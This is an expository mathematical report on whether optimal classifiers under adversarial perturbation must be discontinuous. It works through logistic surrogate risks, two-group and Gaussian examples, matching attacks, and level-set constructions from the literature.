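# Discontinuous optimal predictors under adversarial perturbation, and what continuous classifiers can learn

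## Adversarial risk and the two things that can jump

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "stop sign" or "no stop sign" to a photograph. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) cites an early and well-known result from Madry and colleagues. A large network with ordinary training correctly labelled 95% of test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A network trained to withstand attacks was only 46% accurate under attacks that could shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

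Part of a gap like this may come from imperfect training, and part may be inherent in the problem, since an attacker can make even the best possible classifier err more often. To separate the two causes, we need to know what the best possible predictor under attack looks like. It may have to be discontinuous, with an output that jumps between neighbouring inputs, whereas trained neural networks compute continuous functions. How much this mismatch matters depends on which quantity jumps.

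### Scores, losses and the attacker

The label y of an input x is either +1 or −1. Labels may be noisy, so the same x can appear with either label. We write p(x) for the probability that the label at x is +1.

Most classifiers do not produce a label directly. They compute a score f(x), a real number, and compare it with a threshold t, usually 0. A score at or above the threshold means label +1, and a score below it means label −1. (Papers differ on a score that lands exactly on the threshold. Li and Telgarsky read it as +1, while Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, read it as −1. The formulas below take it as +1.)

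The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its average over all examples is the error rate. Anyone who deploys a classifier cares about this number, but gradient descent cannot minimise it. As Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, points out, its derivative is zero wherever it has one: a slight change to the score almost never changes the label, so there is no slope to follow. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother stand-in. The usual example is the logistic loss,

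ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))),

which is close to 0 when the score has the right sign and is large, equals ln 2 = 0.693 at a score of 0, and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score when the sign is wrong.

The perturbation set P(x), written with a capital P to distinguish it from the probability p(x), contains every input to which the attacker may change x. It is commonly a ball, the set of all points within a perturbation radius r of x. Li and Telgarsky allow more general sets, but require that P(x) be closed, contain at least one point and stay inside the input space, and that a small change in x never make P(x) suddenly include far-off points. The attacker in this literature knows both the score function and the true label, and picks the most damaging point in P(x).

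Each of the two losses now has an adversarial risk, its expected value when the attacker does the worst:

- adversarial zero-one risk = Pr( some u in P(x) receives a label other than y )
- adversarial logistic risk = E[ sup over u in P(x) of ln(1 + exp(−y f(u))) ]

Here Pr and E are the probability and the average over a random example (x, y), and "sup" is the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest one. Replacing the logistic loss in the second line with another surrogate loss gives the adversarial surrogate risk for that loss.

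An adversarial Bayes classifier is a labelling of the input space that minimises the adversarial zero-one risk. An optimal score minimises the adversarial surrogate risk over all measurable functions, which include practically any function one could write down, even a discontinuous one. A predictor's excess risk is its risk minus the minimum risk.

### The optimum without an attacker

If P(x) contains only x itself, the attacker can do nothing and both risks become the ordinary ones. The value f(x) then affects the loss only at x, so one can find the best score by choosing the best number at each input separately.

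Suppose the score at x is s. The average logistic loss there is

p(x) ln(1 + exp(−s)) + (1 − p(x)) ln(1 + exp(s)).

The derivative of this expression with respect to s works out to 1/(1 + exp(−s)) − p(x). It rises steadily with s, so the expression has a single minimum, at the point where 1/(1 + exp(−s)) = p(x). Solving for s gives

s = ln( p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ).

This is the log-odds of label +1. Li and Telgarsky state a more general relation for convex losses, in which a score s corresponds to a predicted probability of ℓ′(−s) / (ℓ′(s) + ℓ′(−s)), where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss. For the logistic loss, this fraction equals 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

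For an input with p(x) = 0.9, the score that minimizes the expected logistic loss is ln 9 = 2.197. At that score, the loss is ln(1 + 1/9) = 0.105 when the label is +1, which happens nine times in ten, and ln 10 = 2.303 when the label is −1, for an average of 0.325. The average rises to 0.413 at a score of 1 and 0.418 at a score of 4, so the logistic loss penalizes both too little and too much confidence. The expected zero-one loss is 0.1 for all three scores, because any positive score predicts the label +1.

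The best score, ln(p(x)/(1 − p(x))), jumps only where p(x) jumps, as long as p(x) stays strictly between 0 and 1, because the logarithm is continuous. If the chance of label +1 rises gradually from 0.2 to 0.9 across the input space, the best score rises gradually from −1.386 to 2.197.

At p(x) = 1 the formula fails for a different reason. No finite score is best, since a larger one always does slightly better. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore allow scores of plus and minus infinity. A finite-valued network cannot attain such an optimum either, but this is also true in ordinary classification, where there is no attacker.

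### Why the attacker ties the values together

Restore the attacker. For an example with label +1 the most damaging point of P(x) is the one with the lowest score, and for an example with label −1 it is the one with the highest. Write low(x) and high(x) for the lowest and highest scores on P(x), again as limits where necessary. The average loss at x is then

p(x) ln(1 + exp(−low(x))) + (1 − p(x)) ln(1 + exp(high(x))).

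This formula resembles the earlier one, but it replaces the single number s with two numbers that both depend on the score over a whole region. The value f(u) at one point u can so affect the loss at every x whose perturbation set contains u. With a ball of radius r, those are all the inputs within r of u. Raising f(u) may help nearby +1 examples if their score was lowest at u, hurt nearby −1 examples if their score becomes highest at u, or do nothing if other points in the neighbourhood already supply both extremes. The best f(u) therefore depends on the values around it.

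A two-input example constructed for this report shows how badly the point-by-point recipe can fail. Suppose inputs a and b are equally common, with p(a) = 0.9 and p(b) = 0.2, and the attacker can turn either into the other.

| Scores at a and b | Ordinary logistic risk | Adversarial logistic risk | Adversarial zero-one risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.197 and −1.386 (log-odds at each input) | 0.413 | 1.921 | 1 |
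| 0.201 and 0.201 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.45 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.45 |

The log-odds scores are optimal without an attacker. Under attack, every example becomes an error, because the attacker can move it to the input where the classifier gets its label wrong. Ignoring the input and scoring 0 everywhere would give a much lower loss. The optimum under attack gives both inputs the score ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.201, the log-odds of the average of 0.9 and 0.2. Averaging the loss formula over a and b gives 0.55 ln(1 + exp(−low)) + 0.45 ln(1 + exp(high)). Any gap between low and high adds to this loss, so the best choice makes them equal.

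Here the perturbation sets overlap completely and the answer is a constant. In realistic problems they overlap partially. x shares part of its set with one neighbour, which shares part of its own with the next, so the choice at one point can constrain the choice far away. Li and Telgarsky study the score function as a whole because of these overlaps. Frank and Niles-Weed make the same point about the formula for the risk, and add that it means even the existence of an optimal score must be proved. They prove it, as do Li and Telgarsky. Because of the overlaps, the log-odds formula no longer applies, so it can't be used to conclude that the score jumps only where p(x) jumps.

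### A jump in the label and a jump in the score

In classification, "discontinuity" can mean a jump in the label or a jump in the score, and the two are easily confused. If the input space is connected and a classifier uses both labels, the label jumps between −1 and +1 across a decision boundary, however smooth the score is. For example, on inputs from 0 to 1, the score f(x) = x − 1/2 is a straight line, but the label still flips at x = 1/2.

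An attacker can exploit the flip to cause errors. If the inputs are spread evenly over the interval and r = 0.05, a tenth of them, those between 0.45 and 0.55, lie close enough to the boundary for the attacker to obtain either label, and so always the wrong one. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, call this share the boundary susceptibility probability. They prove that a classifier's adversarial error rate exceeds the best error rate possible with no attacker by at most the sum of the classifier's ordinary excess error and its boundary susceptibility probability, and by at least half that sum.

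The half comes from label noise. Suppose the boundary at 1/2 is correct, so ordinary excess error is zero. If the labels near it are certain, the attacker turns a tenth of all inputs from right to wrong, and the excess is 0.10. If those labels are coin flips, the classifier was already wrong on half of that tenth, so the attacker adds only 0.05.

A classifier can avoid this added risk by assigning one label everywhere, but then it misclassifies whole regions where the other label is more likely. Zhang and colleagues derive their lower bound from this tradeoff. For the worst distributions in the class they study, some added risk remains even when p(x) is known exactly.

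None of this depends on whether the score is continuous. The continuous score x − 1/2 gives the same labels, and therefore the same adversarial zero-one risk, as a score that equals −1 for x < 1/2 and +1 for x ≥ 1/2. A continuous score can thus produce a jump in the label by crossing the threshold.

A jump in the score, by contrast, affects the surrogate risk, which depends on the score's size as well as its sign. The question is whether the attacker can make the optimal score jump from, say, −1 to +1 without taking the values in between.

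An optimal score with a jump does not show that every optimal score must jump, because optimal scores are not unique. Li and Telgarsky note that the value at a point may not matter if no perturbation set in the data reaches it. Between two clusters of data more than 2r apart, for example, the score can change continuously from one level to the other without increasing the adversarial risk. The jump is unavoidable only when no continuous function attains the minimum risk. Li and Telgarsky remark in an appendix that "the optimal adversarial predictor may be discontinuous" but give no example. Two groups of inputs at a suitable distance are enough to produce one.

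The distinction matters because of what networks can compute. Li and Telgarsky analyse a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (ρ/√m) × Σ a_j max(0, w_j · x),

where the sum runs over m hidden units, each a_j is +1 or −1, ρ is a fixed scale and the weight vectors w_j are what training adjusts. The function max(0, z), known as the ReLU, has a kink at zero but no gap. A weighted sum of such terms is continuous, and so is a deeper network that feeds one layer of them into the next. The same holds for the other standard activation functions, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

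The network above even has a finite Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit change of input), which is at most ρ/√m times the summed lengths of the weight vectors. Larger weights can make the network steeper, but for any given weights, the input must move some distance for the output to go from −1 to +1. The jump in the label comes from the later step of comparing the score with the threshold. If every optimal score has a jump, no setting of the weights reaches the minimum adversarial surrogate risk, regardless of training time or the amount of data. Li and Telgarsky raise this as a potential problem for their own analysis of training, since the best continuous score might in principle have a higher risk than the best measurable one by a fixed amount.

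## Why the optimal score can be forced to jump: a worked example

The optimal score can be forced to jump even when the inputs lie on a line. Suppose half of the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from −h−1 to −h and the other half over the interval from h to h+1, with an empty gap of width 2h between the two groups. The label is +1 with probability 0.1 in the left-hand group and 0.9 in the right-hand group. The attacker can move an input by at most r in either direction, and the loss is the logistic loss. The example and its numbers are original to this report, while the proof methods come from the papers named along the way.

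Without an attacker, the best score is again the log-odds, which is 2.197 on the right and −2.197 on the left, and its risk is 0.325. No data fall in the gap, so the score's values there don't affect the risk. Joining the two levels with a straight line of slope 2.197/h therefore gives a continuous optimal score.

A group's reach is the set of points to which the attacker can move one of its inputs. The right-hand group's reach runs from h−r to h+1+r, and the left-hand group's runs from −h−1−r to −h+r. The two reaches are separate if r is less than h, touch at 0 if r equals h, and overlap if r is greater than h.

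### Reaches that stay apart

Suppose r is less than h, and let the score be 2.197 throughout the right-hand reach and −2.197 throughout the left-hand reach. The attacker can then only move an input between points that have the same score, so the adversarial risk is still 0.325.

No score does better, because the attacker can always leave an input alone. The adversarial risk of any score is therefore at least its ordinary risk, which is at least 0.325, the lowest ordinary risk. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, state this inequality as a general bound, and it is exact in this example. They warn that it may be loose when the attacker is strong, because r does not appear in it.

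We also need to know whether an optimal score could look different. For an input x on the right, the average loss under attack, in terms of the lowest and highest scores within r of x, is

0.9 ln(1 + exp(−low)) + 0.1 ln(1 + exp(high)).

Since high is at least low, replacing high with low can only reduce this expression. The result is the ordinary loss at a single score, which equals 0.325 only if that score is 2.197. So low and high must both be 2.197 for almost every x in the group, and the score must be 2.197 throughout the right-hand reach, except possibly at its end points. Only one input can reach each end point, and a single input has probability zero. By the same argument, the score must be −2.197 throughout the left-hand reach.

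Between the reaches lies a free zone, from −(h−r) to h−r, which the attacker cannot enter. A continuous optimal score has to climb 4.394 across this zone, whose width is 2(h−r). Its slope must therefore be at least

2.197/(h−r)

somewhere, and a straight line needs no more than that. With h = 0.5 the required slope is 4.4 without an attacker, 22 at r = 0.4 and 220 at r = 0.49. The lowest risk is the same at all three radii, so the risk alone gives no sign that the optimal score is getting steeper.

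### Reaches that touch

At r = h, the free zone shrinks to the single point 0, but the proof above still works. For every right-hand input except the one exactly at h, the attacker can reach only points to the right of 0. A score of 2.197 to the right of 0 and −2.197 to the left therefore has adversarial risk 0.325, which is still the lowest possible.

The argument about low and high still applies, so every optimal score equals 2.197 immediately to the right of 0 and −2.197 immediately to the left. It jumps by 4.394 at 0, whatever value we assign at 0, so no continuous function attains the minimum. A steep continuous ramp comes close, and how close depends on how steep it is allowed to be.

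Scaled down to fit within distance 1 of the origin, this example is an instance of the discontinuity that Li and Telgarsky mention in their appendix. The attacker creates the jump by removing the empty gap in which a continuous score could change. With the same data and no attacker, a line of slope 2.197/h is optimal. The lowest risk is 0.325 with or without the attack.

### Reaches that overlap

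Now let r exceed h by a small amount w = r − h. The reaches overlap between −w and w. A point there may have come from either group, but its score cannot be both 2.197 and −2.197.

One candidate score keeps the single jump at 0, with levels −S and S. Right-hand inputs within w of their group's inner edge can then cross 0. The group has width 1, so these inputs make up a fraction w of it. For w = 0.1, the best level is S = ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.450 and the risk is 0.486.

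A score with three levels does better: −T to the left of −w, 0 from −w to w, and T to the right of w. To find T, consider the right-hand group. Its inputs within 2w of the inner edge can reach the zero level, and no right-hand input can get past it to −T. An example labelled +1 therefore suffers a loss of ln 2 if it lies in that strip, and ln(1 + exp(−T)) otherwise. For an example labelled −1 the most damaging score is T, which every right-hand input can reach. The average loss is

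0.9 × 2w × ln 2 + 0.9(1 − 2w) ln(1 + exp(−T)) + 0.1 ln(1 + exp(T)).

The terms that contain T have the same form as the ordinary logistic risk at a single input, with weights 0.9(1−2w) and 0.1. The best T is the logarithm of the ratio of these weights:

T = ln(9(1 − 2w)).

For w = 0.1 this gives T = ln 7.2 = 1.974 and a risk of 0.429, compared with 0.486 for the best single jump. The improvement comes from the examples labelled +1 on the right. With a single jump, the attacker can push a tenth of them onto the wrong level, where each has a loss of 1.661. With three levels, the attacker can reach a fifth of them, but each has a loss of only 0.693. The loss also falls from 0.211 to 0.130 for the examples the attacker cannot reach, because the outer level can be higher (1.974 instead of 1.450). The loss rises from 1.661 to 2.104 for the examples labelled −1 on the right, but they are only a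 tenth of the examples on the right.

### Proving that three levels are best

The bound of 0.325 is too weak to prove that 0.429 is optimal. We need an attack that guarantees at least 0.429 against every score.

Any fixed plan of attack gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk of all scores. Suppose the attacker decides where to move each labelled example without looking at the score. The score's ordinary risk on the moved examples cannot exceed its adversarial risk, because the adversarial risk is calculated using the most damaging moves. So the lowest ordinary risk that any score can achieve on the moved examples, which we can calculate point by point, is such a bound. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the expected worst-case value of a function equals the largest expected value that the attacker can obtain by rearranging the data in this way. Pydi and Jog prove a version that also covers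 attackers who choose their moves at random.

For the two groups, the following plan works. On the right-hand side:

- Examples labelled +1 within 2w of the inner edge move left by r. They land evenly spread between −w and w.
- The other examples labelled +1 spread out leftwards until they evenly fill the interval from r to h+1. None of them moves by more than w.
- Examples labelled −1 squeeze rightwards into the same interval, from r to h+1. None of these moves by more than w either.

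The same happens on the left-hand side, with positions mirrored and labels swapped. Between −w and w the two labels are now equally common at every point, so the best score there is 0. Between r and h+1 the label +1 outnumbers −1 by 9(1−2w) to 1, so the best score is T, and in the mirror-image interval it is −T. For w = 0.1, the lowest ordinary risk on the moved data is 0.429, which equals the adversarial risk of the three-level score, so no score can have a lower adversarial risk.

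When the score's risk equals the attack's guarantee, as here, both are optimal. Pydi and Jog also guess a classifier and an attack and check that their values match, but for the zero-one loss. They remark that in their examples the classifier is easy to guess and the attack is hard to find. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) starts from a score and an attack whose values match for one particular surrogate loss, and shows that the corresponding zero-one values lie between those two equal numbers. The zero-one values must therefore also be equal, so the same score and attack are optimal for the zero-one loss too.

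The matching attack also settles whether the jumps are avoidable. An optimal score has to be the best possible on the moved data, and the planned moves have to be the most damaging ones available against it, or its adversarial risk would be above 0.429. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that optimal scores and optimal attacks always meet these two conditions. Here they determine the score completely:

- Between −w and w it must be 0, since the labels are balanced there.
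- To the right of w it cannot be below T. Otherwise the attacker would have a better move for some +1 examples that lie more than 2w from the inner edge.
- To the right of w it cannot be above T either, or the attacker would have a better move for some −1 examples.

So every optimal score jumps by T at w, and by symmetry at −w.

The same attack plan is thus the strongest possible against every optimal score. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this general property might explain transfer attacks, in which a perturbation designed to fool one neural network also fools another.

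### What the zero level means

A score of 0 corresponds to a predicted probability of one half. Suppose the classifier receives an input u between −w and w. It may be an example labelled +1 that started at u + r, or one labelled −1 that started at u − r. Under the attack above these are equally likely, so the input carries no information about the label. The score of 0 is the best response to a region in which the attacker can make the two groups indistinguishable. (It also lies exactly on the threshold, which causes trouble when scores become labels.)

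The sudden change at w is easier to understand with the conflict graph from *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021). Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label, so for two labels it is the logistic loss in another notation. Each labelled example is a node in the graph, and a link joins a +1 example to a −1 example if their perturbation sets overlap, which means the attacker can move both to the same point. The probabilities of the two labels at that point add up to 1, so the correct-label probabilities that the classifier can guarantee for the two examples add up to at most 1. For finite data sets, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that these are the only constraints, and that minimising the average cross-entropy subject to them gives the lowest adversarial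 risk.

In the two-group example with w = 0.1, the +1 examples near the right-hand group's inner edge are linked to −1 examples near the left-hand group's inner edge. The two kinds are equally common, so each gets a guaranteed probability of 0.5. A +1 example more than 2w from the edge is linked only to the −1 examples in its own group. The remaining +1 examples outnumber these by 7.2 to 1, so it gets a guaranteed probability of 7.2/8.2 = 0.878, and the −1 examples get 0.122. The score jumps because the links to the other group end abruptly.

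Bhagoji and colleagues compute such solutions with an algorithm that starts by guessing one probability for all +1 examples and one for all −1 examples, based on how common the classes are. If it cannot prove the guess optimal, it splits the examples into two sets and repeats the procedure on each. Here the initial guess is one half for every example, which is the constant score 0. As the table shows, this is correct only for large radii.

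| r − h | Optimal score | Lowest adversarial logistic risk |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | can be continuous, with slope at least 2.197/(h−r) | 0.325 |
| 0 | one jump of 4.394 | 0.325 |
| 0.1 | two jumps of 1.974 | 0.429 |
| 0.25 | two jumps of 1.504 | 0.573 |
| 0.4 | two jumps of 0.588 | 0.682 |
| 4/9 or more | 0 everywhere | 0.693 |

As soon as the reaches overlap, the single jump splits into two of about half its size. These jumps move apart and shrink as the radius grows. At w = 4/9 the formula gives T = ln 1 = 0, so the optimal score is 0 everywhere. This score remains optimal at larger radii because its risk is always ln 2 and a stronger attacker cannot lower the minimum risk. A stronger attacker therefore does not always make the optimal score more discontinuous. In this example, the jumps occur only at intermediate radii, h ≤ r < h + 4/9.

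### Gaussian classes need no jump

Overlapping reaches do not always force a jump, and a pair of Gaussian (normal) distributions gives a counterexample. Let the labels +1 and −1 be equally likely. Inputs labelled +1 follow a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², and inputs labelled −1 follow one with mean −m and the same variance. Both distributions extend over the whole line, so any input can carry either label and the reaches overlap everywhere.

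Without an attacker, the log-odds at u are 2mu/s², a straight line through the origin. If the attacker can move inputs by r, and r is less than m, the optimal score is

2(m − r)u/s².

The proof again pairs a score with an attack. Suppose the attacker shifts every +1 example left by r and every −1 example right by r. The moved data still consist of two Gaussians with variance s², now with means m−r and −(m−r), so their log-odds are 2(m−r)u/s². No score can have an adversarial risk below the ordinary risk of this log-odds score on the moved data. The log-odds score attains that bound because it increases from left to right, so the most damaging moves are to shift +1 examples as far left as possible and −1 examples as far right as possible, as this attack does.

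If r is at least m, the attacker can shift each class by m instead. The two distributions then coincide at mean 0, so the input contains no information about the label. The lowest possible risk is ln 2, which a score of 0 everywhere achieves.

Bhagoji and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of dimensions. Their two classes have means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, and the attacker's perturbations come from a convex set symmetric about the origin. The optimal attack again shifts each class as a whole towards the other, by a vector z, and the optimal score is linear with weight vector 2Σ⁻¹(μ − z). In one dimension, with z = r, this gives the formula above.

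The score also changes gradually as the attacker gets stronger. For m = 1 and s = 1, its slope is 2 without an attacker, 1 at r = 0.5 and 0 from r = 1 onwards. But the optimal labelling changes abruptly. Pydi and Jog show that for r below m, the best labelling is the same as without an attacker, with the boundary halfway between the means. Once r reaches m, assigning one label to every input is optimal. They give this as an example of how a small change in the attacker's budget can drastically change the best classifier. The lowest adversarial zero-one risk still changes gradually. By their formula, it is 15.9% without an attacker, 30.9% at r = 0.5 and 50% from r = 1 onwards. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, adds that the best labelling is essentially unique exactly when r is below m. From r = m onwards, labelling everything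 +1 and labelling everything −1 are equally good, and the optimal score of 0 favours neither.

### Sharp edges

In the two-group example with overlapping reaches, the sharp inner edge of each group causes the jump. The density of inputs there goes from zero to its full value at once. Overlap alone does not force a jump, which we can test by making the density rise gradually and keeping everything else the same, including the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the density of each group is 2t at distance t from its inner edge, so that it rises steadily from zero to 2 at the outer edge.

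Take w = 0.1 again, and let the attacker move right-hand +1 examples left by r and left-hand −1 examples right by r. The +1 examples that land on a point u in the overlap zone started at a distance w + u from their edge, and the −1 examples started at a distance w − u from theirs. Their proportions at u are therefore (w + u) to (w − u), and the log-odds are

ln((w + u)/(w − u)).

With sharp edges, both densities were constant and the log-odds were 0 throughout the zone. Now the log-odds rise continuously from large negative to large positive values. The optimal score follows this curve from −2.161 at u = −0.079 to 2.161 at u = 0.079, and is constant beyond those points. It levels off because the attacker can also exploit the −1 labels in the right-hand group, so a higher score there would increase the worst-case loss. A matching attack again exists, using the shifts by r along the curve and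 mixing the remaining examples in constant proportions on either side. The score is steep, with a slope of up to 54, but it has no jump. The outer edges of the two groups are still sharp, but they don't cause a jump because there is no opposing group beyond them.

Softening the edges does not remove the jump when r = h, where the reaches only touch. However thin the data become near the inner edges, there are still inputs arbitrarily close to them, and those inputs still have label +1 with probability 0.9 on the right and 0.1 on the left. The earlier argument about low and high still applies, so every optimal score jumps by 4.394 at 0. The jump comes from the abrupt difference between the two groups' label probabilities, once the attacker has closed the gap between the groups.

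## The general form of the optimal score

We could guess the optimal score for two groups of inputs on a line and confirm it with a matching attack, but for most data distributions there is no obvious guess. Li and Telgarsky construct an optimal score for any distribution by finding the best labelling at each threshold separately, then stacking these labellings. The stacking also shows when a score has to jump.

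### One labelling problem for each threshold

Let ℓ be a convex surrogate loss that falls to zero as the score grows, such as the logistic loss. Its value at a score s is the total amount by which it still has to fall:

ℓ(s) = ∫ −ℓ′(t) dt, over all t > s.

For an example labelled +1, the worst-case loss is ℓ(low(x)), where low(x) is again the lowest score in the perturbation set P(x), so we integrate −ℓ′(t) over every t above low(x). These are exactly the thresholds at which the attacker can cause a misclassification, because some point of P(x) scores below t and is classified as −1.

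For an example labelled −1, the worst-case loss is ℓ(−high(x)). Replacing t by −t in the formula turns this into the integral of −ℓ′(−t) over all t below high(x). At each such threshold t, some point of P(x) scores at least t and is classified as +1, so the attacker again causes an error.

Averaging over all examples gives Li and Telgarsky's decomposition:

adversarial surrogate risk of f = ∫ R_t(f) dt, over all t, where

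R_t(f) = −ℓ′(t) × Pr( y = +1 and some u in P(x) has f(u) < t ) + (−ℓ′(−t)) × Pr( y = −1 and some u in P(x) has f(u) ≥ t ).

Each R_t is the adversarial zero-one risk of the labelling we get by cutting the score at t, except that the two kinds of mistake have different costs. For the logistic loss, a mistake on a +1 example costs 1/(1 + exp(t)) and a mistake on a −1 example costs exp(t)/(1 + exp(t)). The costs are equal at t = 0. At t = ln 9 = 2.197, a mistake on a −1 example costs nine times as much as one on a +1 example. (Leonard Savage wrote losses as weighted sums of zero-one losses as early as 1971, in work on eliciting probabilities. Li and Telgarsky adapt the idea to a setting with an attacker.)

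The risk R_t depends on the score only through its level set at t, the set of inputs that score at least t. Integrating the risk of the best labelling at each threshold therefore gives a lower bound on the risk of every score. A score attains this bound if each of its level sets is a best labelling at the corresponding threshold.

Without an attacker, this recipe gives the log-odds. The label +1 is best at x when exp(t) × (1 − p(x)) ≤ p(x), or equivalently when t ≤ ln(p(x)/(1 − p(x))). The score of x is the highest threshold t at which x keeps the label +1, so it equals this logarithm.

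### Stacking the labellings

With an attacker, the labellings we choose separately at each threshold may not all come from a single score. The level sets of a score are nested, because raising the threshold can only remove inputs. Separately chosen labellings might give an input the label +1 at t = 1 but −1 at t = 0.5, and no score could produce both.

Li and Telgarsky prove that we can always make the best labellings nested. Suppose s < t, and let A and B be the sets of inputs labelled +1 in best labellings at s and t, respectively. Nesting requires B to lie inside A. If it does not, we can replace A and B by their union and intersection, respectively. The new sets are nested and still optimal at s and t.

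A short proof uses a property called submodularity. For any two sets A and B,

R(A ∪ B) + R(A ∩ B) ≤ R(A) + R(B),

where R(A) is the weighted adversarial risk of giving the label +1 to A and −1 to everything else. To see why, consider an example labelled −1, which becomes an error if the attacker can move it into the +1 set. If the attacker can move it into the intersection, it is an error for both A and B, so it counts twice on each side. If the attacker can reach only the union, it counts once on the left and at least once on the right. The same argument works for examples labelled +1, with the sets' complements. Now compare the following quantities:

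0 ≤ R_s(A ∪ B) − R_s(A) ≤ R_s(B) − R_s(A ∩ B) ≤ R_t(B) − R_t(A ∩ B) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because A is optimal at s, and the last because B is optimal at t. The second follows from submodularity. For the third, B contains A ∩ B, so choosing B instead of A ∩ B causes more mistakes on −1 examples and fewer on +1 examples. Raising the threshold from s to t increases the weight on the extra mistakes and reduces the weight on the avoided ones. Since the chain starts and ends at zero, every difference in it is zero, so the union is optimal at s and the intersection is optimal at t.

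It remains to do this for all thresholds at once. Li and Telgarsky use only the rational thresholds, because these can form a list. They go through the list, and at each new threshold they take a best labelling and correct it against all the earlier ones with unions and intersections. They then define

f(x) = the supremum of the rational thresholds at which x has the label +1.

An input labeled +1 at every threshold gets the score +∞, and one labeled +1 at no threshold gets −∞. For an irrational threshold t, the level set of f is the intersection of the sets at rational thresholds below t. This set is also optimal, because the costs vary continuously with t and, when +1 sets shrink to a limit, the risk of the limit set is at most the limit of their risks.

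So an optimal score exists, and its level sets solve every labelling problem, as do those of any other optimal score g. At each threshold, R_t(g) is at least the lowest possible value, and the differences must integrate to zero. A positive difference at one threshold would persist throughout a short interval below it, making the integral positive. A user who considers one kind of mistake nine times as bad as the other could therefore take any exactly optimal logistic score and move the threshold from 0 to ln 9 or −ln 9, without solving a new problem.

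### When the score jumps

Under this construction, a score is continuous at an input u exactly when u lies on the boundary of at most one of its level sets.

Suppose first that the score is continuous at u and equals c there. If t is below c, all inputs close enough to u score above t, so u lies inside the level set. If t is above c, all inputs close enough to u score below t, so u lies outside it. Therefore u can be on the boundary only when t = c.

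Suppose u stays on the boundary while the threshold rises from a to b. At every threshold in between, inputs arbitrarily close to u lie on both sides of the cut. Some of these inputs score about a or less, and others score about b or more, so the score jumps at u by at least b − a.

On a line, we can picture the boundary as a point that moves as the threshold rises. If the boundary moves steadily, the score slopes, and the slope is steeper where the boundary moves more slowly. If the boundary stops while the threshold keeps rising, the score jumps. If it crosses a whole region at a single threshold, the score is flat on that region, because all the inputs there lose the label +1 together.

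Li and Telgarsky's construction allows the boundary to stay in place from one set to the next. A standard proof of Urysohn's lemma builds a continuous function in almost the same way, from nested sets indexed by rational numbers, but it requires the closure of each smaller set to lie in the interior of every larger one. The repair with unions and intersections guarantees only that one set contains the other, so the two may share part of their boundary or even be identical.

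The two-group example with r − h = 0.1 has these optimal level sets:

| Threshold t | Inputs labelled +1 |
|---|---|
| below −1.974 | all |
| between −1.974 and 0 | u ≥ −0.1 |
| between 0 and 1.974 | u ≥ 0.1 |
| above 1.974 | none |

The boundary stays at 0.1 as t rises from 0 to 1.974, which corresponds to the jump in the score found earlier, and it moves from −0.1 to 0.1 at t = 0, which corresponds to the score's flat stretch at 0. At thresholds between 0 and 1.974, the attacker can cause mistakes on +1 examples with probability 0.14 and on −1 examples with probability 0.05. Multiplying these probabilities by the costs and integrating gives 0.1494. Above 1.974, every +1 example is misclassified, and these thresholds contribute 0.0650. Doubling the sum to include the negative thresholds gives 0.4288, which matches the lowest adversarial risk calculated earlier.

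Suppose t is between 0 and 1.974. Moving the boundary away from 0.1 in either direction then increases the loss. If we move it left, we expose −1 examples in the left-hand group and protect equally many +1 examples in the right-hand group, but the loss is now larger on the −1 examples. If we move it right, we expose more +1 examples and protect nothing, because no input in the left-hand group can get past 0.1.

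When r is less than h, we can choose where in the free zone to put the boundary at each threshold between −2.197 and 2.197, so the score doesn't have to jump. A jump at u is unavoidable only if every choice of optimal level sets keeps u on the boundary over a range of thresholds, as happens at r = h.

### A test with densities

For inputs on a line, Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, derives a condition that the boundary of an optimal labelling must satisfy. Suppose the labelling changes from −1 to +1 at u as we go from left to right. Moving the boundary slightly to the right exposes the +1 examples near u + r and protects the −1 examples near u − r. If the labelling is optimal and the densities are continuous at those two places, the gain must equal the loss. With the logistic costs for threshold t included, this gives

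t = ln( density of +1 examples at u + r / density of −1 examples at u − r ).

The optimal score at u is therefore again a log-odds, but it compares examples from two different places. The two places swap where the label changes from +1 to −1. For the two Gaussian classes with means m and −m and variance s², the formula gives 2(m − r)u/s², the straight line found earlier.

The formula also explains why sharp edges matter. If both densities are positive and continuous, only one value of t satisfies the condition at u, so the boundary cannot stay there while the threshold rises, and the score cannot jump at u. A jump can occur if a density is discontinuous at u + r or u − r. In the two-group example, the jump at 0.1 is exactly r away from the inner edge of the left-hand group, where the density drops to zero. A jump can also occur if both densities are zero, because the gain and the loss are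 then zero at every threshold. This is why the jump at r = h remains when the groups have soft edges.

### The same score from the attacker's side

Frank and Niles-Weed obtain an optimal score by starting from the attacker, without constructing any labellings. The attacker replaces the distributions of +1 and −1 examples with altered versions. Limiting each perturbation to r means that each altered distribution must be within ∞-Wasserstein distance r of the original.

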